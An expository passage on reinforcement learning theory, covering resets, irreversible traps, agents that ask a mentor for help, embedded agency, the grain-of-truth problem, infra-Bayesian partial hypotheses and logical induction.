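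Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) later studied how much help an agent needs from its environment in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*. They show that neither letting the agent return to any state it has already seen nor letting it start episodes from a varied selection of states is enough in general. Learning becomes feasible with both, if the selection covers the possible next states well enough and a small number of hidden states generate all the observations.

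The ordinary lock would be easy if the agent could start from other states. Starting with the first 19 digits already correct, it could learn the last digit in one try. It could then start with 18 correct digits and learn the 19th, and so on, for 20 tries in total. In *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, Gene Li (2026) constructs a lock on which this method fails, even though the class contains the best policy and the starting states cover everything that any policy can reach. A second lock follows the first and hides its results. From the extra starting states in the first half, the average reward is the same unless every remaining action that matters is correct, and rewards from those in the second half give no information about the code. The number of episodes needed therefore still grows exponentially with H. Li obtained these results with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Pro.

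A stronger condition on the starting states reduces this growth without removing it. Suppose the starting states cover, up to a constant factor, every state that one action can reach from any state. The agent can then divide the H steps into √H blocks and learn the last block first, trying random actions throughout each block. With two actions and 100 steps, a block has 1,024 possible action sequences, while the whole episode has about 10^30. Errors in later blocks can grow as the agent works backwards, but only at block boundaries. The number of episodes is therefore exponential in √H instead of H. Li proves that no deterministic method that returns a policy from the class can avoid this exponential growth in √H in general.

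All of these methods depend on the agent being able to begin a new episode after a failure.

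## Mistakes that cannot be undone, and asking a mentor for help

A mistake bound is useful only if the learner can tolerate mistakes. Nineteen mistakes in a million rounds would be excellent for a spam filter but alarming for a surgical robot. Some actions also have permanent effects, so one mistake can leave the agent with no reward in every later round. A *trap* is an outcome from which the agent can never recover. When traps are possible, even a class of two hypotheses can be unlearnable.

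### Two environments and one chance

Suppose an agent has two actions, X and Y, and does not know which of two environments it is in. In the first environment, choosing X in the first round leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 in every later round, and choosing Y leads to a state that gives 0 in every later round, whatever the agent does afterwards. In the second environment, the effects of X and Y are swapped.

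Let p be the probability that the agent starts with X. The best policy earns T − 1 over T rounds in either environment. The agent's expected regret is therefore (1 − p)(T − 1) in the first environment and p(T − 1) in the second. These add up to T − 1, so at least one is (T − 1)/2 or more, and no agent can have sublinear regret in both environments.

The two hypotheses, "X is right" and "Y is right", form a class with VC and Littlestone dimension 1. In the classical online game, a learner makes at most one mistake on this class. Here the agent also learns which environment it is in after one action, but by then it is too late to use that knowledge. Unlike the earlier proof that policy regret can be linear, this one fixes both environments in advance, so it does not require an adversary that knows which action the agent is more likely to choose.

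*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of environments to show that most regret bounds don't account for irreversible mistakes. Some assume that there are no traps. Others assume that the agent starts again after each episode, or measure its regret only from the state it has already reached. By that last measure, an agent in the bad state has no regret, since every action there is equally useless. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to have low regret in this sense, for sufficiently general environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. For example, suppose an agent picks an action at random in 1 per cent of rounds, and one of its ten actions is always fatal. Its chance of surviving is about 37 per cent over 1,000 rounds and about 1 in 22,000 over 10,000 rounds.

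### Delegating to an advisor

The agent needs some information that does not come from its own trial and error. Kosoy lets it hand any single decision to an advisor, who never enters a trap and has at least some small probability of choosing the best action. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. It samples a hypothesis that still seems plausible and follows the best policy for it during a block of rounds. Before each action, it checks whether, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take that action. If so, the action is safe under all of them and the agent takes it; otherwise, it hands the decision to the advisor.

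In the example with X and Y, neither action passes this check. The agent delegates once, sees which action the advisor takes, and has no regret.

Kosoy's bound is for an agent that discounts later rewards, so it in effect plans over some number of rounds, h. Its regret is of order h^(3/4), and the number of times it delegates to its advisor is of order h^(1/4). For h equal to a million, these are about 32,000 and 32, ignoring factors that grow roughly as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. The agent may perform much better than its advisor, who only has to be safe and occasionally right. But the proof requires finitely many states and hypotheses.

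*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of possible worlds, such as all those that a computer program can simulate. The agent keeps the worlds it considers most probable, adding them in order until the total probability it assigns them reaches, say, 95 per cent. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value among those worlds. This makes it avoid anything new, so it also has a mentor, whom it asks for help more often when the mentor seems likely to do much better. In the long run its policy becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability of asking tends to zero.

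They also prove a safety guarantee that doesn't require specifying the disaster. For any event in a broad class chosen beforehand, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause it. If the event ever happens, an action by the mentor will have caused it first. Both results assume that the true world is on the list, and the calculations are intractable in general. The performance guarantee compares the two policies from the situation the agent has reached, so only the safety guarantee protects the agent from traps.

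### Survival as a product

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) replaces the list of possible worlds with the dimensions from learning theory. In each round, the agent sees an input of n numbers and either takes an action or asks the mentor. If asked, the mentor reveals the action that the mentor's policy prescribes, and the agent takes it. The policy must be fixed, but it need not be optimal.

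The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole game. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality it can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It has to learn entirely from the mentor's answers.

When payoffs are multiplied, the usual standard of a low average loss per round is far too weak. If each of a million rounds carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, the average loss is tiny, but the agent's chance of surviving every round is only about 1 in 22,000. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the logarithm of the mentor's chance of survival minus the logarithm of the agent's, so a regret of 0.01 means the agent's chance is about 1 per cent lower than the mentor's. They require the total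 regret, not only the average, to tend to zero as the number of rounds T grows. This is possible because the agent knows T in advance and can be more careful in a longer game.

The agent also needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that there is a number L such that, for any two inputs x and x′,

difference in payoff at x between the mentor's action for x and the mentor's action for x′ ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

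Their example is a spot on an X-ray. If a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot, ignoring a 3.1 mm spot in the same place and of the same density is probably safe. If L is 0.01 per millimetre, copying the answer for the 3 mm spot adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

### Why a mentor is not enough for every class

Even with a perfect mentor and local generalization, an agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the mentor's policy can be arbitrary. Plaut and colleagues prove this by dividing the inputs between 0 and 1 into many equal sections and choosing the safe action in each by a coin flip. The safe action always has payoff 1, while the other action's payoff is 1 at the edges of a section and falls towards the middle as steeply as local generalization permits. Because both actions are safe at the edges, knowing the safe action in one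 section does not help the agent predict the safe action in the next.

Suppose L is 1, the inputs are uniformly random, and the agent may ask the mentor 10,000 times in a million rounds. With 20,000 sections, it can ask in at most half of them. It has to guess in the rest, so it is wrong in about a quarter of all rounds. A wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 80,000, but 250,000 wrong actions leave the agent with about a 4 per cent chance of survival, while the mentor is certain to survive.

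The policies in this example shatter any set with one point from the interior of each section, so the class has VC dimension 20,000. The proof uses more sections for a longer game, and the dimension grows without limit.

### Hedge with questions

If the class of possible mentor policies has finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth, a simple algorithm works. It runs Hedge on a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class. Each round goes as follows:

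1. With a fixed probability, the agent asks the mentor and uses the answer to update Hedge's weights.
2. Otherwise Hedge proposes an action.
3. The agent looks for the nearest recorded input for which the mentor gave that same action. If none lies within a set distance r, the present input counts as unfamiliar, and the agent asks the mentor and records the answer.
4. If there is such an input, the agent takes the proposed action.

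Hedge keeps the number of wrong actions low, and the third step limits the harm from each one. Suppose Hedge wrongly proposes ignoring a spot. The agent follows the proposal only if the mentor ignored another spot within distance r of this one. By local generalization, the mistake then adds at most L × r to the risk of catastrophe.

The number of questions is harder to bound because the agent may have to ask about almost the same input more than once. When Hedge proposes action 1 and the mentor answers 0, the agent still has no nearby example of action 1, so it may have to ask again. Without such repeats, each question would concern an input far from all earlier ones, and the agent would soon run out of such inputs. Plaut and colleagues note that the repeats happen only when Hedge is wrong, and they have already bounded how often that happens.

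The regret bound is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Both also contain factors for the dimension d, the smoothness of the inputs and log T. The regret bound is also proportional to L, and the bound on questions depends on how widely the inputs are spread. If we ignore all these factors, then with one feature and a million rounds the agent asks at random in a tenth of rounds and sets r to 0.0001. It makes about 100 mistakes, each adding 0.0001 to the regret, for a total of 0.01. The table shows how the two bounds change with the number of features.

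| Features in each input | Regret factor | Questions in a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 251,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 966,000 |

With ten features, the agent asks the mentor for help in 72 per cent of rounds, and the bound still allows its chance of survival to be about 40 per cent lower than the mentor's. A longer game helps very little, because reducing the regret factor to 0.01 would take 10^42 rounds, and the agent would still ask in a tenth of them.

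The omitted factors can make the bound on the number of questions even larger. One of them is the greatest distance between two inputs, raised to the power n. With n = 10 features that each range from 0 to 1, that distance can be √10, and its tenth power is 100,000. The bound is then far larger than the number of rounds.

These guarantees are therefore vacuous for inputs such as camera images, which contain thousands of numbers each. An agent needs about (1/r)^n examples to have one within distance r of every possible input of n numbers. Real images fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, and an agent might need far fewer questions if it measured similarity by a few relevant features. Someone would first have to find those features and show that local generalization holds for them.

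### Acting in a world without resets

We want agents to do more than avoid catastrophe, which a robot might manage by never moving. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2026) extends the method to agents that collect rewards in a world where each action affects the next state. The state space may be infinite, some states may be impossible to leave, and nobody resets the agent. Regret is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state minus the agent's total reward, with each following its own path. If the agent enters a trap the mentor would have avoided, its regret therefore includes the reward it misses in every later round.

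The local generalization assumption now applies to the transitions. If the agent copies the mentor's action from a similar state, the probabilities of the possible next states change by at most L times the distance between the two states. The other assumptions are unchanged. The mentor's policy belongs to a known class, and either that class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the transitions are smooth.

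To see why this is enough, suppose the agent and the mentor start in the same state, with chance events matched as closely as possible. They stay together when the agent takes the mentor's action, and separate with probability at most L × r when it makes a mistake. After separating, the agent may lose up to 1 in every remaining round. Its expected loss is therefore at most the number of mistakes plus T times the total probability of separating. If that probability tends to zero as T grows, the regret is sublinear.

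The number of mistakes is also smaller than in the first analysis. Plaut and colleagues use the fact that the mentor's policy fits all of the mentor's answers, so the learning problem is realizable. A learner that received every answer would make about d log T mistakes, plus a term for the smoothness of the inputs. A learner that received a tenth of the answers would make about ten times as many mistakes.

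Regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again up to other factors. With one feature and a million rounds, each is about 32,000, so the agent loses about 3 per cent of the greatest possible reward. If it asks 100,000 questions instead, the same analysis reduces the loss to about 100. With ten features, both figures rise to about 530,000, so having many features remains a serious obstacle.

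Kosoy's agent could improve on its advisor, but this one cannot do so deliberately, because it never uses its rewards and learns only to act as the mentor would. This result improves on Kosoy's by letting the agent act in infinitely many states without a list of possible environments.

### What the agent has to be given

The guarantees require the mentor's policy to belong to a class of policies specified in advance. This is a strong assumption for a human mentor. A doctor who is tired in the evening, or who sees something the agent's input doesn't include, may give different answers to the same input, and then no policy in the class fits all the answers.

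A large class also takes a lot of memory, because Hedge has to store a weight for every policy on its list. For the papaya rectangles, with VC dimension 4, two features and a million rounds, the bound on the length of the list is more than 10^25. Plaut and colleagues hope to avoid such lists with the methods that use an ERM oracle against smooth adversaries, but have not yet shown that this works.

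The mentor also has to be very safe. A mentor with a risk of one in a million per round has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million rounds, and the agent's guarantee is relative to the mentor's chance. Plaut and colleagues argue that if no mentor is almost always safe in some application, perhaps nobody should use an agent there. This seems right, though it excludes tasks that are dangerous for people too. The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts, which may be possible in planned surgery but not in a car about to crash.

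Similarity is probably the hardest condition to meet. The agent doesn't need to know L or the features that make two situations similar, but it must be able to measure how far a new input is from the recorded ones. If the risk rises abruptly for spots larger than 3 mm, an agent that measures distance by size alone will treat a dangerous spot as familiar. Plaut and colleagues compare this task to detecting inputs unlike the training data, which they call a major open problem.

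The agent needs some assumption of this kind. Suppose every departure from the mentor's action is fatal, and the mentor takes action 1 in just one of 100,000 equal sections of [0,1] and action 0 elsewhere. Each such policy takes action 1 on a single interval, so the class of policies has VC dimension at most 2. With a million uniformly random inputs, about ten fall in each section. An agent that asks 10,000 questions can cover at most a tenth of the sections, so there is about a 90 per cent chance that it will act in the special section without having asked there. It will then almost certainly choose action 0, since guessing 1 anywhere else would be fatal. Plaut and colleagues prove that finite VC dimension and smooth inputs are not enough without local generalization.

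In a decision process, smoothness also limits how predictable the environment can be. At most 1/σ different states can ever be the certain result of an action. A machine that responds predictably in thousands of different situations therefore has a very small σ, and the bound contains 1/σ. Finite Littlestone dimension is a more useful condition for such a machine, but it excludes even thresholds on [0,1].

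### Adversarial inputs and finite VC dimension

Thresholds are learnable with a mentor even when an adversary chooses every input. An adversary that bisects must place its inputs closer and closer together, and under local generalization, mistakes on such inputs do less and less harm, so the agent may keep making mistakes for the whole game and still survive.

In their first paper, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that uses this fact. It divides the line into g intervals per unit of length. The first time an input falls in an interval, the algorithm asks the mentor, and it repeats that answer for later inputs in the same interval. After T/g rounds in one interval, it splits the interval in half and asks again in each half. Only an interval that contains the cut point can cause mistakes. Each split halves the loss from a mistake there, so the losses at successive levels add up to at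 most twice the loss at the first level.

For thresholds on [0,1] with a million rounds and g = 20,000, the agent asks at most 100,000 questions and its regret is at most 0.01 × L, with all constants included. The same method works for any mentor policy on a line that changes its action only a limited number of times.

Finite Littlestone dimension is therefore not necessary for learning with a mentor. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether finite VC dimension is always enough against an unrestricted adversary, and in their later paper they still assume either smooth inputs or finite Littlestone dimension. The algorithm for the line does not settle the question, because its regret bound is too weak for half-planes. The agent would divide the plane into small squares, but a straight boundary crosses many of them, and the adversary can cause mistakes in every square it crosses. With Q questions,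 the same calculation gives only a regret bound of order T/Q, which does not fall below 1 unless the agent asks in every round.

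## Environments that no hypothesis in the class describes

The agents in the previous section relied on a class that contained either the real environment or the mentor's policy. An agent that learns the environment for itself needs the real environment to be in its class. This assumption is much stronger than realizability for papayas, because a hypothesis about the environment has to describe everything that affects what the agent will observe, including people, other programs and the computer the agent runs on.

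### A world that contains the agent

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant described this difficulty in *Embedded Agency* (2019). The usual theory treats an agent like someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game and could in principle hold a complete model of it. A real agent is part of the world it reasons about and is smaller than that world.

An agent with n bits of memory has 2^n possible states. A world that consists of this agent and one light switch has 2^(n+1) states, so the agent cannot represent the exact state of the world. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes this idea with an environment whose dynamics simulate the agent in a finite part of its state. Such an environment always has more capacity than any agent inside it.

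A short law might still describe this world, as the laws of physics do, but to work out what the law predicts, the agent would have to simulate itself and everything around it. Appel and Kosoy (2025) conclude in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any hypothesis class containing an exact description of the physical world would be intractably large.

Even a small environment can fall outside the class if it can predict the agent. Suppose the environment contains a copy of the agent's program. In each round it runs the copy on the history so far and outputs the opposite of the copy's prediction, so the agent is wrong every time. This environment needs hardly more computing power than the agent, but it cannot belong to the class if the agent has a finite mistake bound for that class. If the agent randomises, the environment can still make it wrong at least half the time. A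 spammer who has a copy of the filter and sends only messages that pass it is an example.

### Agents that predict each other

The same problem arises when two learning agents interact, even if neither is hostile. Ideally, each agent's hypothesis class would include the other's policy. But that policy is a best response to beliefs about a class of policies, and computing a best response may take more computational power than any policy in the class has. For example, the hypothesis class of Marcus Hutter's idealised agent AIXI contains every computable environment. AIXI is not computable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is outside that class.

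In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever, each playing a best response to its beliefs about the others. They showed that if each player's prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the policies the others really use, play converges to an approximate *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain much by changing policy alone. Such a prior contains a *grain of truth*. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

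*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma to give an example of a policy class that contains its own best responses. For each round t, the class includes a policy that cooperates until round t or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. It also includes a policy that never defects first. For example, if a player is sure that its opponent will start defecting in round 10, its best response is to start defecting in round 9, and that policy is also in the class.

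The class loses this property when tit-for-tat is added. A player who expects the opponent to defect soon may want to defect first, then cooperate again in case the opponent is playing tit-for-tat and will cooperate in return. The original policies never return to cooperation, and tit-for-tat never defects first, so this best response is outside the enlarged class.

In 1997 John Nachbar proved that this difficulty arises in many repeated games. Roughly, suppose a class of policies is closed under simple changes such as renaming the actions, and includes a deterministic counterpart to each of its randomised policies. Then the class cannot both let the players learn to predict each other and contain good responses to their beliefs. Matching pennies shows why. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. If both used deterministic policies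 and learned to predict each other perfectly, both would win every round, which is impossible.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Leike and colleagues avoid Nachbar's theorem with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that every agent can consult. An agent can ask it whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if the program consults the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

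Allowing the oracle to answer randomly in this case defeats the diagonal argument. A program can query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. The oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the one case where a random answer is allowed. A fixed-point theorem shows that a single oracle can answer all such queries consistently.

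Programs with this oracle can compute every computable policy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. Leike and colleagues used it to prove that agents in an unknown game converge to approximate equilibria, provided that the agents explore by following hypotheses drawn at random from their current beliefs. Agents that only maximise expected reward may avoid an action for ever because they suspect a trap.

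The 2016 paper did not fully prove the result for Kalai and Lehrer's setting, where the game is known and the agents maximise expected reward. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues supplied that proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They also answered a 2001 objection from Dean Foster and Peyton Young. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same value. Adding a small random real number to each reward makes the probability of exact equality zero, so the players stop randomising and fail to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and so excludes such arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until the values are equal.

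In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use the oracle for agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each agent's hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself, and it can treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, an agent following classical game theory would defect, but the embedded agent cooperates because it expects the copy to make the same choice.

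Whether the grain-of-truth problem is solved depends on what counts as a solution. Wyeth and colleagues call their result a formal and general solution, while Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, still list the search for a general and natural class as open. The mathematical problem seems to be solved for agents that share an oracle. But no program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Programs can approximate some of these oracles ever more closely, but they cannot compute how close they are. Many different oracles are also possible, and Wyeth and colleagues concede that it is hard to justify assuming that all players use the same one. For instance, there is no obvious reason why two companies' trading programs would share an oracle.

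### Low regret inside the class, total failure outside it

An agent might still do well if its class contains a good approximation to the world. A low regret bound does not guarantee that it will, because the bound applies only to environments in the class.

Suppose an agent chooses X or Y in each round and then observes a 0 or a 1. The loss is 1 for Y and 0 for X, regardless of the observation. The loss in round t (starting from 0) has weight 0.001 × 0.999^t, so later rounds count for less and the weights add up to 1. The class contains every environment that draws each observation independently from a distribution that depends only on the current action.

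Now consider an agent that plays Y for as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and switches to X for ever at the first deviation. In any environment in the class, the pattern soon breaks. If a 1 has probability p after Y, the agent's expected number of rounds with Y is at most

(2 − p) / (1 − p + p²)

which is never more than 2.16. Each of these rounds has weight of at most 0.001, so the worst regret inside the class is about 0.002. But in an environment whose observations really do alternate, the agent plays Y for ever and its regret is 1, the largest possible.

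A larger class can exclude this failure. A machine with two states produces the alternating sequence, so an agent with low regret in every environment with finitely many states must learn to play X there. But the same failure can occur on another sequence, such as one that has a 1 in round n exactly when n is *square-free*, meaning not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1. Every finite-state environment gives a long stretch of this sequence a tiny probability, so the agent can fail on it and still have low regret in all of those environments. The sequence follows a simple rule, so a real environment could well produce it.

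A more sensibly designed agent, which minimises expected loss, never plays Y if it knows that its actions do not influence the observations. If it thinks they might, it can still go wrong. Suppose each 1 now adds 10 to the loss, and the observations spell out a promise in Morse code that if the agent plays Y until round 1,000, the next 1,000 observations will be 0. If the agent's prior makes such messages likely only in worlds where they are true, it will play Y. When the promise fails, a longer one follows, and the agent may play Y again. It can waste a substantial fraction of its rounds this way, even though no single hypothesis in its class involves a trap.

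This needs a strange prior, and a preference for short programs may be safer. In 2011 Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that a predictor which considers all programs and gives shorter ones more weight eventually learns that every second bit of a sequence is 0, even if the other bits follow no computable pattern. But that predictor is not computable, and it does not choose actions.

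### Why agnostic regret does not settle the matter

Agnostic regret bounds hold even if no hypothesis in the class describes the data. They remove much of the difficulty for a passive predictor, because its choice of rule does not affect the data.

A bandit algorithm with low regret against the two fixed actions would also abandon Y in the alternating environment, because the agent's actions do not affect the observations there. But an agent in a large world does not know whether its actions have later effects. If they do, policy regret is the right measure, and no agent can keep policy regret low in every environment.

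Limiting what the environment can do within an episode is not always enough either. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Kosoy and Pathak add that bandit regret grows with the square root of the number of policies, so even a finite class can be too large to learn in practice. For the lock with 1,048,576 codes, that square root is 1,024.

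### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, keeps the idea of a true hypothesis but lets it describe only some regularities of the environment and leave everything else open. Instead of one probability distribution, a hypothesis gives a *credal set*, a closed, convex set of distributions (convex means it includes every mixture of its members). The agent judges each action by its worst expected result over this set. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) presents this decision rule as an alternative to choosing a single prior.

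The difference matters when an opponent can predict the agent. Suppose a stranger picks one of two yes-or-no questions, and the agent may bet on its answer, winning $1.10 if it is right and losing $1 if it is wrong. The agent has no idea what either answer is. If it assumes that the stranger's choice is unrelated to its own errors, it expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But suppose the stranger knows the answers, can foresee the agent's guesses, and picks a question the agent will get wrong whenever there is one. The agent then wins only when both its guesses are right, which happens a quarter of the time, so it loses an average of 47.5 cents per bet. An infra-Bayesian agent can use a hypothesis in which each answer is equally likely to be yes or no and the stranger's choice is left open. Its worst-case expected gain from betting is then negative, so it declines, without having to model the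 stranger.

For repeated decisions, let V be the highest average reward that any single action guarantees under the true hypothesis, whatever the environment does within the limits of that hypothesis. Then

regret after T rounds = T × V − (expected total reward of the agent)

If the true hypothesis is only that X yields an average reward of at least 0.6, the agent has to average about 0.6 per round. If the class also contains the hypothesis that Y yields at least 0.7, and that is true too, the agent has to average about 0.7. The environment may react to all of the agent's past actions, as long as these lower bounds hold.

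### A Littlestone dimension for partial hypotheses

The simplest version of the idea uses no probabilities. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, gives the example of predicting where a car will be a moment from now. Physics limits the possible positions, and the driver chooses among them. Each hypothesis assigns a set of possible labels to each instance, and the learner also predicts a set. The prediction is correct if it includes the label that occurs and no label that the true hypothesis excludes. Without the second condition, the learner could always be correct by predicting every label.

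The *ambiguous Littlestone dimension* equals the best mistake bound for deterministic learners in this game. It is defined using trees that may have more than two branches at a branching point, with one branch at each point marked as special. Each ordinary branch on a path counts as one step, but a special branch counts only if the hypothesis at the end of the path excludes one of the other labels offered at that point. The dimension is the largest d for which some tree has at least d counted steps on every path.

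In the classical game, the adversary can force either a bounded number of mistakes or a mistake in every round. Kosoy proves that the ambiguous game with finitely many labels has a third possibility, in which the number of mistakes over N rounds grows roughly as √N. This happens when the ambiguous dimension is infinite but the ordinary Littlestone dimension, computed by treating each set as a single label, is finite.

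For example, suppose a whole number k always has label 1, while every other number may have label 0 or 1. Predicting "0 or 1" for k is a mistake, but the learner gets no evidence of it, because the label 1 fits both possibilities. A good compromise over N rounds is to predict "0 or 1" for each number until it has appeared √N times with label 1 only, and then to predict 1 until a 0 appears. The learner makes at most √N mistakes on k. At most √N numbers appear often enough to change its prediction, and each of these other than k causes at most one mistake. Over a million rounds the total is at most 2,000, and Kosoy's theorem shows that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 1,000.

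Learning with partial hypotheses still requires a finite dimension. An ordinary hypothesis is the special case in which every set has one member, so the bisecting adversary still forces a mistake in every round for thresholds on [0,1]. The theory also requires one of the partial hypotheses to be true, and Kosoy reports that classical methods do not seem to extend to the case where none is.

### Learning to act on partial hypotheses

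With probabilities and actions, the problem becomes a *robust bandit*. Appel and Kosoy adapt the decision-estimation coefficient to it. In the original version, the agent learns whenever its current estimate differs from the true model. In the robust version, a hypothesis can allow many behaviours, so only predictions outside its credal set count as differences. If the adapted coefficient shrinks quickly enough and the agent estimates well enough, its regret grows as T raised to a power below 1. No agent can achieve this if the coefficient shrinks too slowly.

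Appel and Kosoy make the estimates with an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the market's predictions contradict it, and another bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards. The market sets its prices so that the total wealth stays constant whatever happens. No bettor can therefore profit for ever, so the predictions must agree with every true hypothesis in the long run. With 1,000 hypotheses and 95 per cent confidence, the squared distances between the market's predictions and a true hypothesis add up to at most 10.6, however many rounds there are.

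This method takes too much computation in general. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient one for hypotheses that consist of linear equations linking the action to the average outcome. Actions are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, and the reward is also linear. The agent keeps a region of outcomes it has learned to expect and picks the action with the best worst case, penalizing outcomes outside the region instead of excluding them. It repeats that action until the average outcome is surprising enough, then enlarges the region to include it. Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the region's size, so only about log T enlargements can occur. If the environment never produces some of the outcomes it could, the agent never learns about them and does not need to.

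The regret over T rounds is of order √T, up to logarithms and factors for the size of the problem, and no learner can improve on √T. Kosoy and Pathak first obtained a bound of order T^(2/3), and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved it to order √T. For a million rounds, that reduces the main factor from 10,000 to 1,000.

Small changes make the problem intractable. If the outcomes fill a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions) instead of a ball, finding the best action is NP-hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where learning is hard even though finding the best action is easy once the hypothesis is known.

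### How much the worst case guarantees

Partial hypotheses fully fix the original example with X and Y if the class includes the hypothesis "anything can happen". Under this hypothesis, always playing X guarantees a loss of 0, while the faulty agent has a loss of 1 if the observations alternate. Low regret under this hypothesis therefore prevents the failure in every environment, including ones nobody anticipated.

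Critics object that such guarantees become weak when the agent's loss also depends on the rest of the world. Suppose again that each observation of 1 adds 10 to the agent's loss. If anything can happen, the worst case is a 1 in every round, so the best possible guarantee is a loss of at most 10 per round. An agent that always plays Y on the alternating sequence loses only 6 per round on average, so it may keep playing Y forever without violating its regret bound. Similarly, an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns could touch it again after enough unexplained good luck.

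The main reply is that adding a few partial hypotheses restores the guarantee. If the class includes "every second observation is 0", always playing X guarantees a loss of 5, so the faulty agent's loss of 6 is too high. The hypotheses need to describe only a little of the truth, as the square-free sequence illustrates. About 60.8 per cent of rounds have a square-free number, so an agent that plays Y along this sequence loses about 7.08 per round.

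| What the hypothesis states | Loss per round that X guarantees | Does low regret exclude the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | No |
| A 0 in every round divisible by 4 | 7.5 | No |
| A 0 in every round divisible by 4 or 9 | 6.67 | Yes |

The last hypothesis leaves two thirds of the observations unspecified and makes no use of square-free numbers. A classical agent would need a hypothesis that describes the sequence much more closely.

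This is real progress, but it does not settle which partial hypotheses would be enough for the physical world while still fitting inside an agent. A general hypothesis such as "events I cannot explain cause an average loss of at most c per round" would help, but it is hard to state in a form the agent can learn. If the average covers a fixed number of rounds, the hypothesis fails in an environment with longer and longer runs of bad luck. If the average covers the agent's whole lifetime, testing the hypothesis may take a large part of it.

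Defenders also argue that the stove example misrepresents how a sensible algorithm would behave. Such an algorithm follows the best policy for some hypothesis that still seems plausible, so it touches the stove only if a plausible hypothesis makes that worthwhile. A rich enough class may always contain such a hypothesis, and then exploring requires some risk. This is a fair defence of those algorithms, but their regret bound alone does not support it. Infra-Bayesianism does not solve the problem of traps either, because the two environments in which one wrong action cannot be undone are a special case of its hypotheses.

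So far the evidence is mostly theorems. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements worst-case planning for finite problems, which are much smaller than the environments that motivated the theory.

### A guarantee against bettors

*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and co-authors introduced in 2016, helped inspire Appel and Kosoy's market. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs will output, and treats them as prices. It guarantees that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. The guarantee does not require any trader to have a complete model of the world. Suppose every even-numbered bit of a computable sequence is 0. A trader that uses only this pattern could keep profiting while the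 price of "the next even-numbered bit is 0" stayed well below 1, so the price must approach 1. The method can also assign consistent probabilities to statements about its own future prices, because those prices are program outputs too. But the guarantee holds only in the limit and does not bound the number of errors along the way. The known algorithm is computable but far too slow to use. It also produces beliefs without choosing actions, so it gives no bound on an agent's regret.
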